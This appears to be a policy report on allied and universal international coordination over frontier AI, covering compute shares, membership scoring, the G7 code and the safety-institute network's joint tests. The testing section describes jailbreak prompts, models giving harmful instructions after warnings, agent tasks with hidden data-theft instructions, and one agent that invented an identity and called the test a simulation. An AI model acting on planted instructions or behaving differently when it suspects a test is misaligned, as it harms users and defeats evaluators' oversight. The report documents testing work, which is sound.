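# Allied-bloc and universal coordination in international AI governance

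## What it means for states to coordinate on AI

States coordinate on artificial intelligence when two or more governments agree to act on it together. Their agreement can range from a joint statement of principles to a treaty that limits what companies may build and provides for inspections to check compliance. Since 2023, governments have produced many statements of principles but very few treaties of this kind.

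Arrangements for coordinating on AI also differ in which states they include. Some include only the United States and its allies, some are open to every state, and a few include only the United States and China. People tend to call all of these "international cooperation", which makes them hard to argue about. Apart from being signed by governments, an agreement among allies to secure their chip supply has little in common with an agreement between rivals not to build a dangerous system.

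### Frontier AI, compute and the two leading states

Most of the more demanding proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The UK Government Office for Science described these in a 2023 paper as "highly capable general-purpose AI models that can perform a wide variety of ...". Models that were at the frontier in 2023 are far behind it now, so governments that write rules for frontier systems have to keep revising which systems count.

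Developers train and run these systems on computing power, or compute, which in practice mostly means advanced chips. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, it matters how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it. Compute is also the easiest part of frontier training for a government to monitor or restrict, because chips come from a few factories and sit in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, whereas a new training method can be sent by email. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The same report puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022.

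Most of it is in one country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, largely from customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves roughly 18% for everybody else. For the training of frontier models the concentration is greater still. A chart by Poleg, drawn from Epoch's database of notable models, gives the two countries nearly all of the estimated training compute. (The database is a selection of models, so the chart is a poor guide to what a country can do with AI in general.)

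The United States and China each have several developers working near the frontier of AI capabilities, as noted in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses data up to about the end of 2025, American developers built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. People call this gap the *lead* and usually measure it in months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a newer estimate, by Mozilla, for the Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

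A single estimate, in months, of the US lead over China hides differences between capabilities. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) describes a UK-US study in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Someone worried mainly about AI-assisted hacking would have judged the US lead in July 2026 rather comfortable, while someone looking at general capability would have been less sure.

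An attempt to limit or test frontier systems has to take both the United States and China into account. An arrangement without the United States would miss the most capable models, and one without China would hold back the leaders while competitors a few months behind carried on. Epoch AI puts the average American lead at seven months, so a pause of that length by American developers alone would use it up if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might slow down too, to the extent that they learn from American models, but nobody knows how large that effect is. *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of narrowing the gap by "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It adds that the practice is common across the industry, including among American companies.

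Other states matter too, though often because of something the two leaders need from them. Taiwan's chip factories are the obvious case.

### Who coordinates with whom

*Allied-bloc coordination* is joint action on AI among states aligned with the United States, with China excluded. An example is the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

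*Universal coordination* is an arrangement open to all states, in which both the United States and China take part. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is designed this way, since any member state may join.

In *two-power coordination*, the United States and China make agreements directly with each other. The newest agreement is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House announced after a summit in September 2026 and which includes a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

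Universal coordination, as defined here, must be open to any state and include both the United States and China. Many arrangements meet only one of these conditions. China's World AI Cooperation Organization is designed to admit any sovereign state without a test of its values, according to Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, written shortly before its launch. It would count as universal only if the United States joined. Both powers attended the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, along with some two dozen other countries, but Britain chose the guests. This report therefore leaves the summit between the allied-bloc and universal categories.

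China can also organise a bloc of its own, creating two groups of states that each coordinate internally, with little or no coordination between them. Yurieva, in *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, sees the beginnings of this in 2026. Pax Silica, the American-led coalition for securing chips, minerals, energy and data centres, had 24 signatories by June. China's organisation followed on 17 July with 29 founding members. Yurieva treats "two competing AI camps" as one of several possible outcomes, and notes that some countries may end up in both.

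Zhang attributes the split to the two governments' different views of what cooperation is for. American policy starts from security and works through trusted networks and controlled access to the best models, while Chinese policy starts from development and stresses wide participation and help for countries that lack the technology. As Zhang says, each position serves the interests of the government that holds it. Most developing countries would rather deal with both sides than pick one, and if that preference holds, it will be hard to divide the world into two closed blocs. It seems more likely that the United States and China, each with its closest partners, will stay firmly apart while many other states work with both.

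Scholars call these coexisting bodies a *regime complex*, a set of institutions that partly overlap on one subject, with none in charge of the others. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) used the term for the rules on seeds and genes, and *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) applies it to AI.

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed a single body for superintelligence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. Klein and Patrick write that less than a year later the search for one institution had faded, because the problems were too varied and the politics too difficult. They see an advantage in having several institutions instead, since governments can choose a different membership for each problem. The drawback is that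 a government that dislikes an existing body can set up a competitor, which they think is especially likely between adversaries such as the United States and China. To reduce this risk, they recommend widening participation on at least some issues, and they call Britain's decision to invite China to the Bletchley summit prudent for that reason.

### Depth, breadth and cross-rival coverage

The term "international cooperation" conflates several properties, including breadth and depth, which have long been familiar to scholars of treaties. *Breadth* is how many states an arrangement admits. *Depth* is how much it requires of its members, from shared statements to verified limits. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) argue in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that there is a trade-off between the two, and that a central body for AI would probably have to restrict its membership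 to impose strong obligations or weaken those obligations to gain members.

Seeking both broad membership and deep commitments often causes delay. By one account, 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. The later deal was both broader and deeper, so states can sometimes have both, but it took more than eleven times as long. A negotiation of that length that began when ChatGPT launched would end in mid-2030.

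Guey and colleagues find the same trade-off in AI institutions. Western-led bodies tend to gather states that already share values, accepting a smaller membership in exchange for cohesion. China's proposal aims for the widest possible membership, but its common rules are thin as a result.

The climate example in Cihon and colleagues points to something that breadth and depth leave out. Negotiators watered down the 2015 Paris Agreement so that the American president could join without asking the Senate, where ratification looked unlikely. The paper treats this as depth given up for breadth. In terms of breadth, though, the negotiators gained exactly one country. They paid so much for it because of which country it was. (They did not keep it for long, either: American participation, as the paper notes, proved temporary.)

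*Cross-rival coverage* is whether a single arrangement binds the leading AI powers that compete with each other, currently the United States and China. It is closer to a yes-or-no question than a quantity.

Some invented arrangements show how far the three can come apart.

| Arrangement | Depth | Breadth | Cross-rival coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 193 UN members sign a statement that AI should be safe | Low | Full | Yes |
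| Twelve US allies inspect one another's largest data centres | High | Low | No |
| The United States and China cap the size of training runs and admit inspectors | High | Two states | Yes |
| Every state except the United States and China bans systems above a set size | High | Nearly full | No |

In the last two rows, a ban that 191 of 193 states adopted would have a breadth of 99% but would reach only about 18% of the world's AI compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate of where the chips have gone since 2022. A cap that only the United States and China agreed would have a breadth of 1% and would reach about 82%. These figures are rough, since companies in one country can own or rent chips in another, but the gap is large enough to show that a count of members can be almost useless for judging whether an arrangement affects frontier development.

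Something like the fourth row has happened in a shallow form. In 2021 all 193 states then in UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI, including China. The United States, the country with the most capable AI systems, was outside the agency at the time and did not adopt the recommendation when it rejoined in 2023, as Klein and Patrick note.

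Including many states and including rivals may also pose different problems for negotiators. Adding a hundredth member mostly takes more time and dilutes the text, whereas adding a second superpower raises a problem of trust, since each side has to believe that the other is keeping its word about systems it very much wants. An agreement between two rival powers avoids the difficulties of a large membership but still faces the full problem of trust. The September 2026 dialogue is easy to sign partly because it requires so little. Berkowitz observes that nobody has made clear which incidents would warrant using the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

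### Scenario axes and the question of who

Governments that cannot predict how AI will develop sometimes plan with scenarios, which are detailed accounts of several plausible futures. A *scenario axis* is an uncertain factor that takes different values in different scenarios. Common axes include how capable AI becomes and how far states cooperate.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) shows how the method works. For the first version, in 2023, the office chose five factors that it judged both important and highly uncertain, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. The team threw out those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The 2026 version has six factors, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

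One of the six is "Global cooperation". At the low end, rivalry over the most powerful and militarised systems drives fragmentation and conflict, and supply chains break down. At the high end, competition and militarisation continue, but "nations agree on shared AI governance standards" and supply chains are fairly stable. The description doesn't specify which nations agree. In the Augmented Growth scenario, which has one of its strongest scores for cooperation, the countries that align on safety standards are allies.

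That raises the main question. If two worlds have the same amount of coordination but different participants, are they the same kind of world?

Suppose that in 2030 thirty states hold their developers to the same safety tests and let one another check the results. The thirty could be the United States and 29 partners, without China, or they could include China in place of one of those partners. Depth and breadth are the same in both cases, so an axis that measures only how much states cooperate would give them the same score. Such an axis would also be misleading if there were two rival blocs, because total coordination rises whenever either bloc gains a member or tightens its rules, even if relations between the blocs get worse.

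There is a reasonable case for keeping the axis as it is. Every scenario simplifies, and adding another axis with two values would double the number of combinations from 32 to 64. The amount of coordination may also determine who takes part, if deep coordination is only possible among friendly states. Yurieva disagrees, holding that competition inside a shared framework differs from competition between rival frameworks, but offers little argument for this.

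The Government Office for Science wants departments to test their policies against each future scenario and see which policies work. This suggests that a distinction between scenarios is worth recording if some policy would succeed on one side of it and fail on the other. Suppose a British department plans to rely on the shared safety tests to keep dangerous models away from British users. The tests cover the Chinese models that anyone can download only if China takes part, so without China the department needs another plan.

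## How to measure who is inside an arrangement

A count of states treats Malta and the United States as equals, so a planner who wants to record who coordinates, as well as how much, needs a better measure of membership. In June 2026, Guey and colleagues tried a richer one. They scored fifteen international instruments and bodies that deal with AI from their public documents to see where China's World AI Cooperation Organization would sit among them. They published every score, so anyone can check the work.

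### Scoring fifteen arrangements

The *entry gate* is the test a state must pass to join an arrangement. Guey and colleagues define four: shared values, technical capability, region, and statehood alone. Their breadth score runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership. Their score for formal machinery runs from 0 to 5, with one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a clear list of members.

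To score values, they rated how strongly each founding text stresses seven families of principles, giving each family 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of the seven go into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text that stressed only rights and safety would score −2, and one that stressed only the other three would score +3. A text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, so zero isn't quite neutral.

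These are the scores for nine of the fifteen:

| Arrangement | Entry gate | Breadth | Machinery | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Values | 0.30 | 3 | −1.5 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Values | 0.25 | 3 | −1.0 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Values | 0.40 | 4 | −1.5 |
| OECD AI Principles | Capability | 0.50 | 4 | −1.0 |
| EU AI Act | Region | 0.33 | 5 | −2.0 |
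| Bletchley summit | "Club" | 0.60 | 2 | −1.0 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Statehood | 1.00 | 3 | 0.0 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Statehood | 1.00 | 3 | +1.0 |
| China's organisation (as proposed) | Statehood | 1.00 | 1 | +2.0 |

Guey and colleagues find that the bodies that screen members by shared values also lean towards rights and safety. The scores support this in one direction, since all four bodies that screen by values score −1.0 or −1.5, while the four open to any state score zero or above.

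Eight of the fifteen arrangements have negative scores, but only four of those eight have a values gate. The EU's AI Act has the lowest score, and its gate is regional. Western or like-minded governments set up all eight, which could explain both the gate and the values.

The method also accounts for part of the pattern. The coders used a body's founding text to determine both whom it admits and what it stands for, so a text that opens with democracy and human rights affects both results. The formula also includes openness, which a body that admits everybody will usually praise. This second effect is limited because no principle can add more than one point. Without the openness term, China's organisation would still score at least +1.0 and the G7 process at most −1.5.

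Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and their subject is a Chinese government project, so it is reasonable to look for bias. The scores show little sign of favouritism. Guey and colleagues give China's organisation 1 out of 5 for machinery, the joint lowest mark, and present this as a substantive finding. The larger problem is that they coded the organisation from its founding statement, before it had opened, and compared it with bodies that already had a record and in some cases a negotiated legal text, even though promises tend to be broader than rules. They acknowledge this limitation, and also that they have not yet tested whether different coders would arrive at the same scores.

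Their main claim is that no established body combined universal membership with an agenda of sovereignty and development, which left a position for China to fill. UNESCO is close to a counterexample. It is open to all, scores +1.0, and gets the same top mark for development as China's organisation. The position looks empty only if the cutoff is set between +1.0 and +1.5, the score of China's own 2023 initiative.

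### What a breadth score leaves out

Breadth is the least reliable of the scores, but it matters most for the question of who coordinates. Guey and colleagues give no formula for it, and the scores do not follow the number of members. The African Union has 55 members and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, has 11, yet their AI documents both score 0.33. The network of safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, began with nine states and the EU but scores lower than the seven-member G7 process, perhaps because many other states have since backed the G7 process. The Bletchley declaration, signed by 28 states and the EU, scores 0.60, while China's organisation, with 29 founding members, scores 1.00.

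The score seems to measure how open a body is to new members rather than how many states have joined, so it is a poor guide to who its members are. Openness is still useful to know, because a body open to all can grow without changing its rules.

Guey and colleagues also list Bletchley's entry type as "club", which is not one of their own four gates. They use the same label for the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 and for a statement by BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China. The label fits Bletchley because Britain chose the guests, but it suggests a group of friendly states, and China signed. Six months later, ten states and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration without China. Bletchley scores 0.60 and Seoul 0.55. Someone relying on those scores would miss that the United States and China signed the same text at Bletchley but not at Seoul.

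The machinery score doesn't measure depth either. The Council of Europe convention binds the states that ratify it and the OECD principles are voluntary, yet both score 4. The G7, which has no charter or permanent secretariat, scores 3, the same as the UN bodies.

### Weighing members by compute

Another way to measure membership is to add up the AI compute located in the member states. The newest country figures are still those of Epoch AI from October 2026, with 72% in the United States and about 10% in China. Customs records can reveal this much because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the release. 何 adds that the United States took 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average, hence the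 lower share of compute. (The article wrongly places Epoch AI at the University of Washington, so its extra details need some caution.)

The G7's exact share of compute cannot be calculated from figures for the United States and China alone, but it must lie between 72% and 90%. The lower limit assumes that the other six members had no compute, and the upper limit assumes that they had all the compute outside the United States and China.

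The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) has older figures, up to July 2025, for large computing clusters. The European Union had 30% of the capacity outside the United States and China. If that split still holds, the EU has about five of the remaining 18 percentage points, and everyone else, from Japan and Britain to India and the Gulf states, has about 13. Epoch AI described Germany, Japan and France as marginal in its cluster data from May 2025. The G7's share is therefore probably in the high seventies. However, the clusters in the Federal Reserve's figures make up only 10 to 20% of world capacity, so the true share could be noticeably different.

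The same limits apply to any US-led group without China. Pax Silica has between 72% and 90% of the world's compute, and so would a coalition of every state except China. Adding China to any of these groups raises the limits to 82% and 100%.

Compute share therefore depends mostly on whether the United States is a member, then on whether China is, and only slightly on anyone else. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An American law binding those five companies could alone cover nearly as much compute as an agreement among the whole G7.

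The shares also depend on what is counted. The October figures count chips by where they end up, but many large clusters can be used remotely, so location does not show who uses them, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner instead, and estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025. That estimate excludes smuggled chips, which may be a large omission. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by then (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's compute.

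The right count depends on what the arrangement does. Inspectors who visit data centres need to know where the chips are. A rule about which models a company may train applies wherever the company trains them, including on machines it rents abroad. The two counts can differ for the five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi, which appears in Epoch AI's cluster database. The Emirati company G42 is to build and run it with several American companies. If the United Arab Emirates stayed outside an arrangement, inspectors would have no right to enter the site, but rules on American developers could still cover the models they trained there.

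Projects like this could shift the shares within a few years. The Federal Reserve puts the US share of cluster capacity in July 2025 at 83%, excluding China because it had too little information on plans there. Adding projects announced through 2030 lowers the US share to 54%, with 3% in the EU and 43% in the rest of the world. Companies will never build many of these projects. But if they build even half of those outside the United States and the EU, a G7 agreement will cover a smaller share of the world's compute than it would now, and partners such as India, South Korea and the Gulf states will matter more.

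### Whether both rivals are inside

China has a tenth of the world's AI compute, so an arrangement that leaves it out has a gap of ten percentage points by that measure. The gap may soon shrink, since Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier with that share, so for anyone worried about a competitor catching up during a pause, China's absence accounts for most of the gap in coverage.

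How much this matters depends on how strongly compute determines who leads in AI. If it determines nearly everything, China will fall behind and its absence from an arrangement will matter less each year. If Chinese developers can keep up through better methods or by learning from American models, China's falling share of compute will make an arrangement without China look more complete than it is.

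Cross-rival coverage avoids the problem because it does not depend on compute. It does require judging which powers are leading. For now there are two, but if a third state built frontier systems, the test would have to include it.

The table below compares eight arrangements on breadth, compute and cross-rival coverage. The compute shares come from Epoch AI's October figures and are given as a range where individual members' shares are unknown.

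| Arrangement | Members | Breadth score | Share of world AI compute | Binds both powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 | 1.00 | Nearly 100% | Yes |
| UNESCO recommendation | 193 | 1.00 | Up to 28% | No |
| China's organisation | 29 | 1.00 | 10–28% | No |
| Bletchley declaration | 28 and the EU | 0.60 | 82–100% | Yes |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 7 | 0.30 | 72–90% | No |
| Safety institute network (at launch) | 9 and the EU | 0.25 | 72–90% | No |
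| Pax Silica | 24 | Not scored | 72–90% | No |
| US–China dialogue of September 2026 | 2 | Not scored | 82% | Yes |

The UNESCO recommendation and China's organisation tie with the UN dialogue for first place by breadth score, but they come last by compute because the United States belongs to neither. The US–China dialogue has the fewest members of the eight arrangements but covers 82% of the compute. That figure falls within the range for the G7 process, so the two cannot be ranked by compute. Only the last column distinguishes them, and it matters more than the other three for a government that wants to slow frontier development without giving a rival the lead.

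However, an arrangement can get a yes in that column without requiring much of either power. The UN dialogue gets one because both powers are UN members and may take part, whether or not they send anyone. Bletchley produced a declaration with no obligations that a government could check, and the US–China dialogue has so far required little more. In all three cases, the two rivals accepted the same text or forum without having to give up anything in their AI programmes.

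## Shared rules and model testing among allies

Two allied arrangements deal directly with how companies build and test frontier AI. The G7 governments wrote a code of conduct for developers through the Hiroshima Process and arranged for companies to report publicly on how they follow it. The ten members of a separate network of AI safety institutes compare their methods for testing models. Both are voluntary, and China takes part in neither.

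### The G7 code and the company reports

The G7 launched the Hiroshima Process in 2023, when Japan chaired the group. That year the members agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The G7 then asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that compares its members' policies, to find a way to monitor how companies apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

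According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD tested a reporting framework with 20 organisations in ten countries and opened it to everyone in February 2025. Participating companies describe how they manage risks, including how they assess them, report incidents and share information. The OECD publishes the answers in full under each company's name, and later writes an analysis of them all. On its list of submissions, the OECD warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code.

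Nineteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, filed in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025 and announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The OECD's analysis came out that September. Many of the organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways of finding and reducing risks, including AI-assisted tools and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

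In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler second version, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications on them or merely use them. It also covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. More than 50 organisations promised to file under the new version, according to the OECD (2026), and about 20 of them had done so by 19 November.

The list then held 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Sixteen organisations had reported in both years, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Amazon and the French developer Mistral had promised new reports but not yet filed them. Neither year includes a report from Meta, any Chinese developer, or any organisation from Britain or Italy, although both countries belong to the G7. France went from no reports in 2025 to ten in 2026, the year it chaired the group, so French recruiting at home may explain much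 of the growth. The newcomers include the operator of the Paris metro, and a Korean preparatory school has now reported twice. Such reports fit the OECD's aim of attracting smaller organisations but add little to public knowledge of frontier AI.

Even the frontier developers' reports are hard to compare. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the code calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems without technically defining either word. Two companies can therefore both report that their models are robust and mean different things.

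The G7 has had more success in gathering supporters. In May 2024 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a framework of "like-minded nations" (Nordot, 2024). It began with at least 49 countries and regions and had 66 by March 2026, when it met in Tokyo, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*. Some participants are well outside the American alliance system. Viet Nam joined in December 2024, and Cambodia's minister of post and telecommunications spoke at the Tokyo meeting. The group adopted an action plan there for 2026, which members carry out "on a voluntary basis". Asking so little of members seems to have helped the G7 win wide support for its text.

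### What the safety institutes tested

The people who test models have to agree on what "robust" means in practice. Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes for this purpose in November 2023, and other governments followed. In November 2024, the institutes and equivalent offices launched an international network in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the original statement of intent but took part only through the EU.

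The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the founding institutes as "technical organisations" and sets out plans for research, testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and help for countries with less expertise. Of these, testing has produced the most so far.

| Joint test | Lead institutes | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
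| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 | School maths, reading, multilingual questions |
| Second, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Harmful requests of five kinds, plus a cybersecurity strand |
| Third, July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Two unnamed models (fraud and leaks) | 9 | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents, plus a cybersecurity strand |

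The pilot is the most instructive of the three because the testers got different results and found out why. Three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems. Singapore measured 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams swapped code and output logs and found that the scores differed because they had set different limits on answer length and their programs picked out the final answer in different ways (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Once they had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

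On the reading test, scores ranged from 73.3% in Britain to 82.7% in the United States, and this time the gap was not caused by a bug. The American team had spent longer refining its instructions to the model and had told it to reason step by step. Two competent teams could differ by more than nine points on the same model just by making different reasonable choices.

For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some asked for help with violent or financial crime, and others were jailbreaks, which try to trick the model into dropping its safeguards. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese, though results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. Protection against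 jailbreaking was weakest. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model would open with a warning and then give some of the harmful instructions anyway. Catching this takes a fluent reader, and the network had them for every language it tested that February.

The third test moved from chat to agents. An agent might get an openly criminal task, or a harmless one with an instruction to steal the user's data hidden in a file. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates of 33% to 57% for the larger model, depending on the language, and 14% to 35% for the smaller one. The best results in the earlier chat test were around 99%.

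That drop should be interpreted cautiously. On some of the harmless tasks, an agent failed if it refused or could not work its tools, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution, so some of the low score reflects incompetence. A few agents also seemed to notice that the tools were fake. One invented an identity, used it to apply for a social security number and described the exercise as a simulation. Each language had 156 tasks, each run only once, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

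The institutes also tested two AI models as judges of the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one model's judgements differed from the human annotators' in 15% to 36% of cases and the other's in 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. These differences matter to anyone hoping to use AI judges to make testing in many languages cheaper, since paying human annotators is the expensive part.

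Members did not share the work evenly. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record of all three tests and found that the lead institutes always ran the models themselves. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third test and also translated and marked answers, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. There is no record of Canada running one either, so money alone does not explain the pattern. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a bigger role.

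### From "safety" to "measurement"

The United States did not take part in the third test. By then, its government had renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025) report in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that they saw a draft document presenting the change as a "re-focus" of priorities.

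It is less clear how much changed in practice. The network had worked on measurement from the start, and the pilot's organisers had said they were not looking for new safety results. The new name may simply have made it easier for the Americans to stay, and they did host the San Diego meeting. But joint testing seems to have stopped. In November 2026, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues wrote that they had found no published exercise after the one in July 2025.

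In February 2026 the network published guidance listing points on which its members agreed. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out these points. Members agreed, for instance, that testers should decide what a test is for before they run it and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat them. They had not settled what information testers should share and what they should keep back.

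NAAIMES published the first full best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July, when members met in Seoul. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's best performance and find bugs. Much of it addresses problems the three teams had run into during the pilot twenty months earlier. Guidance on agents is next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

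### China's absence and its own institute

China had attended the summits that led to the network, but it did not sign the statement of intent at Seoul in May 2024 and was not a member when the network launched. Some Chinese experts joined individual meetings in San Francisco. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the explanations observers offered at the time: Chinese bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared founding an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina could not establish which was right.

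Li and Li (2024), in *Can't leave China out of AI*, an opinion article in the state-owned *China Daily*, write that China chose to keep its distance from Western-centred efforts to set global norms. They end by insisting that nobody should exclude China from setting those norms. Both positions could be sincere if China objects to joining groups whose rules others have already written.

China presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions, with Tsinghua University as its hub. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, found that its main function was to represent China abroad. At the time, it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year. Its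 website was only in English. CnAISDA did not test models itself, though some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

The people behind CnAISDA are more impressive than the organisation itself. They include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who has warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. CnAISDA's launch document proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, and a UN-centred framework for safety institutes worldwide to share what they learn. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mostly to gain a seat in international discussions. They think its founders do worry about catastrophic risks but had not yet turned their new standing into safety rules in China.

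### Whether to admit China

Just before the network's launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argued for some form of Chinese participation in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They argue that dangerous systems can do harm across borders, and that safety standards are more likely to diverge if a country near the frontier has no part in discussing them. They suggest that China could become an associate member without a vote, or that particular Chinese researchers and institutes could join individual projects as observers. Each project would have a fixed end date, so one that went badly would not continue indefinitely.

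RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes a Cold War precedent. The United States shared permissive action link technology, which helps prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear launches, with the Soviet Union. An existing history of contact between experts from the two countries made this easier, while the lack of such a history hindered sharing with China and Pakistan.

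RAND also raises the most serious objection. A test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks could help someone train a model to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers short of advanced chips. Chinese researchers will probably make many of the same discoveries eventually, but RAND thinks even a few months' lead could matter. It therefore prefers to start with less technical subjects, such as incident reporting, where the United States could learn from China, whose AI regulations already require it.

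The strength of this objection depends on what the members show one another. The pilot used public benchmarks and a model that anyone could download. The organisers of the second test put its data online, and most of the tasks in the third came from public collections. A Chinese observer would have picked up some practical know-how from the discussions, but little that a careful reader of the reports could not. The danger is in more sensitive work, for which Adan, Guest and Araujo would share methods only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. Such a rule would probably exclude Kenya as well as China. Canada's institute made a similar distinction in 2026, arguing that testers should publish their aims and methods but withhold material on hacking and on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

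Leaving China out also makes conflicting test results harder to interpret, and the pilot gives some idea of how large this problem could be. Two allied institutes got scores more than nine points apart on the same reading test. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. The benchmarks are different, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but differences in method can clearly be as large as the disputed differences between countries. If a Chinese institute declared a model safe and an allied one declared it dangerous, neither government would know whether the model or the test was responsible.

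Allies can get round part of this by testing Chinese models themselves, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3, but only once the models are public. Chinese testers could also follow the network's published guidance without joining. But written guidance may not be enough, since the three pilot teams met every week and still had to read one another's code before their maths scores agreed. Giving Chinese testers an observer's seat in tests that use only public material would address this at little risk.

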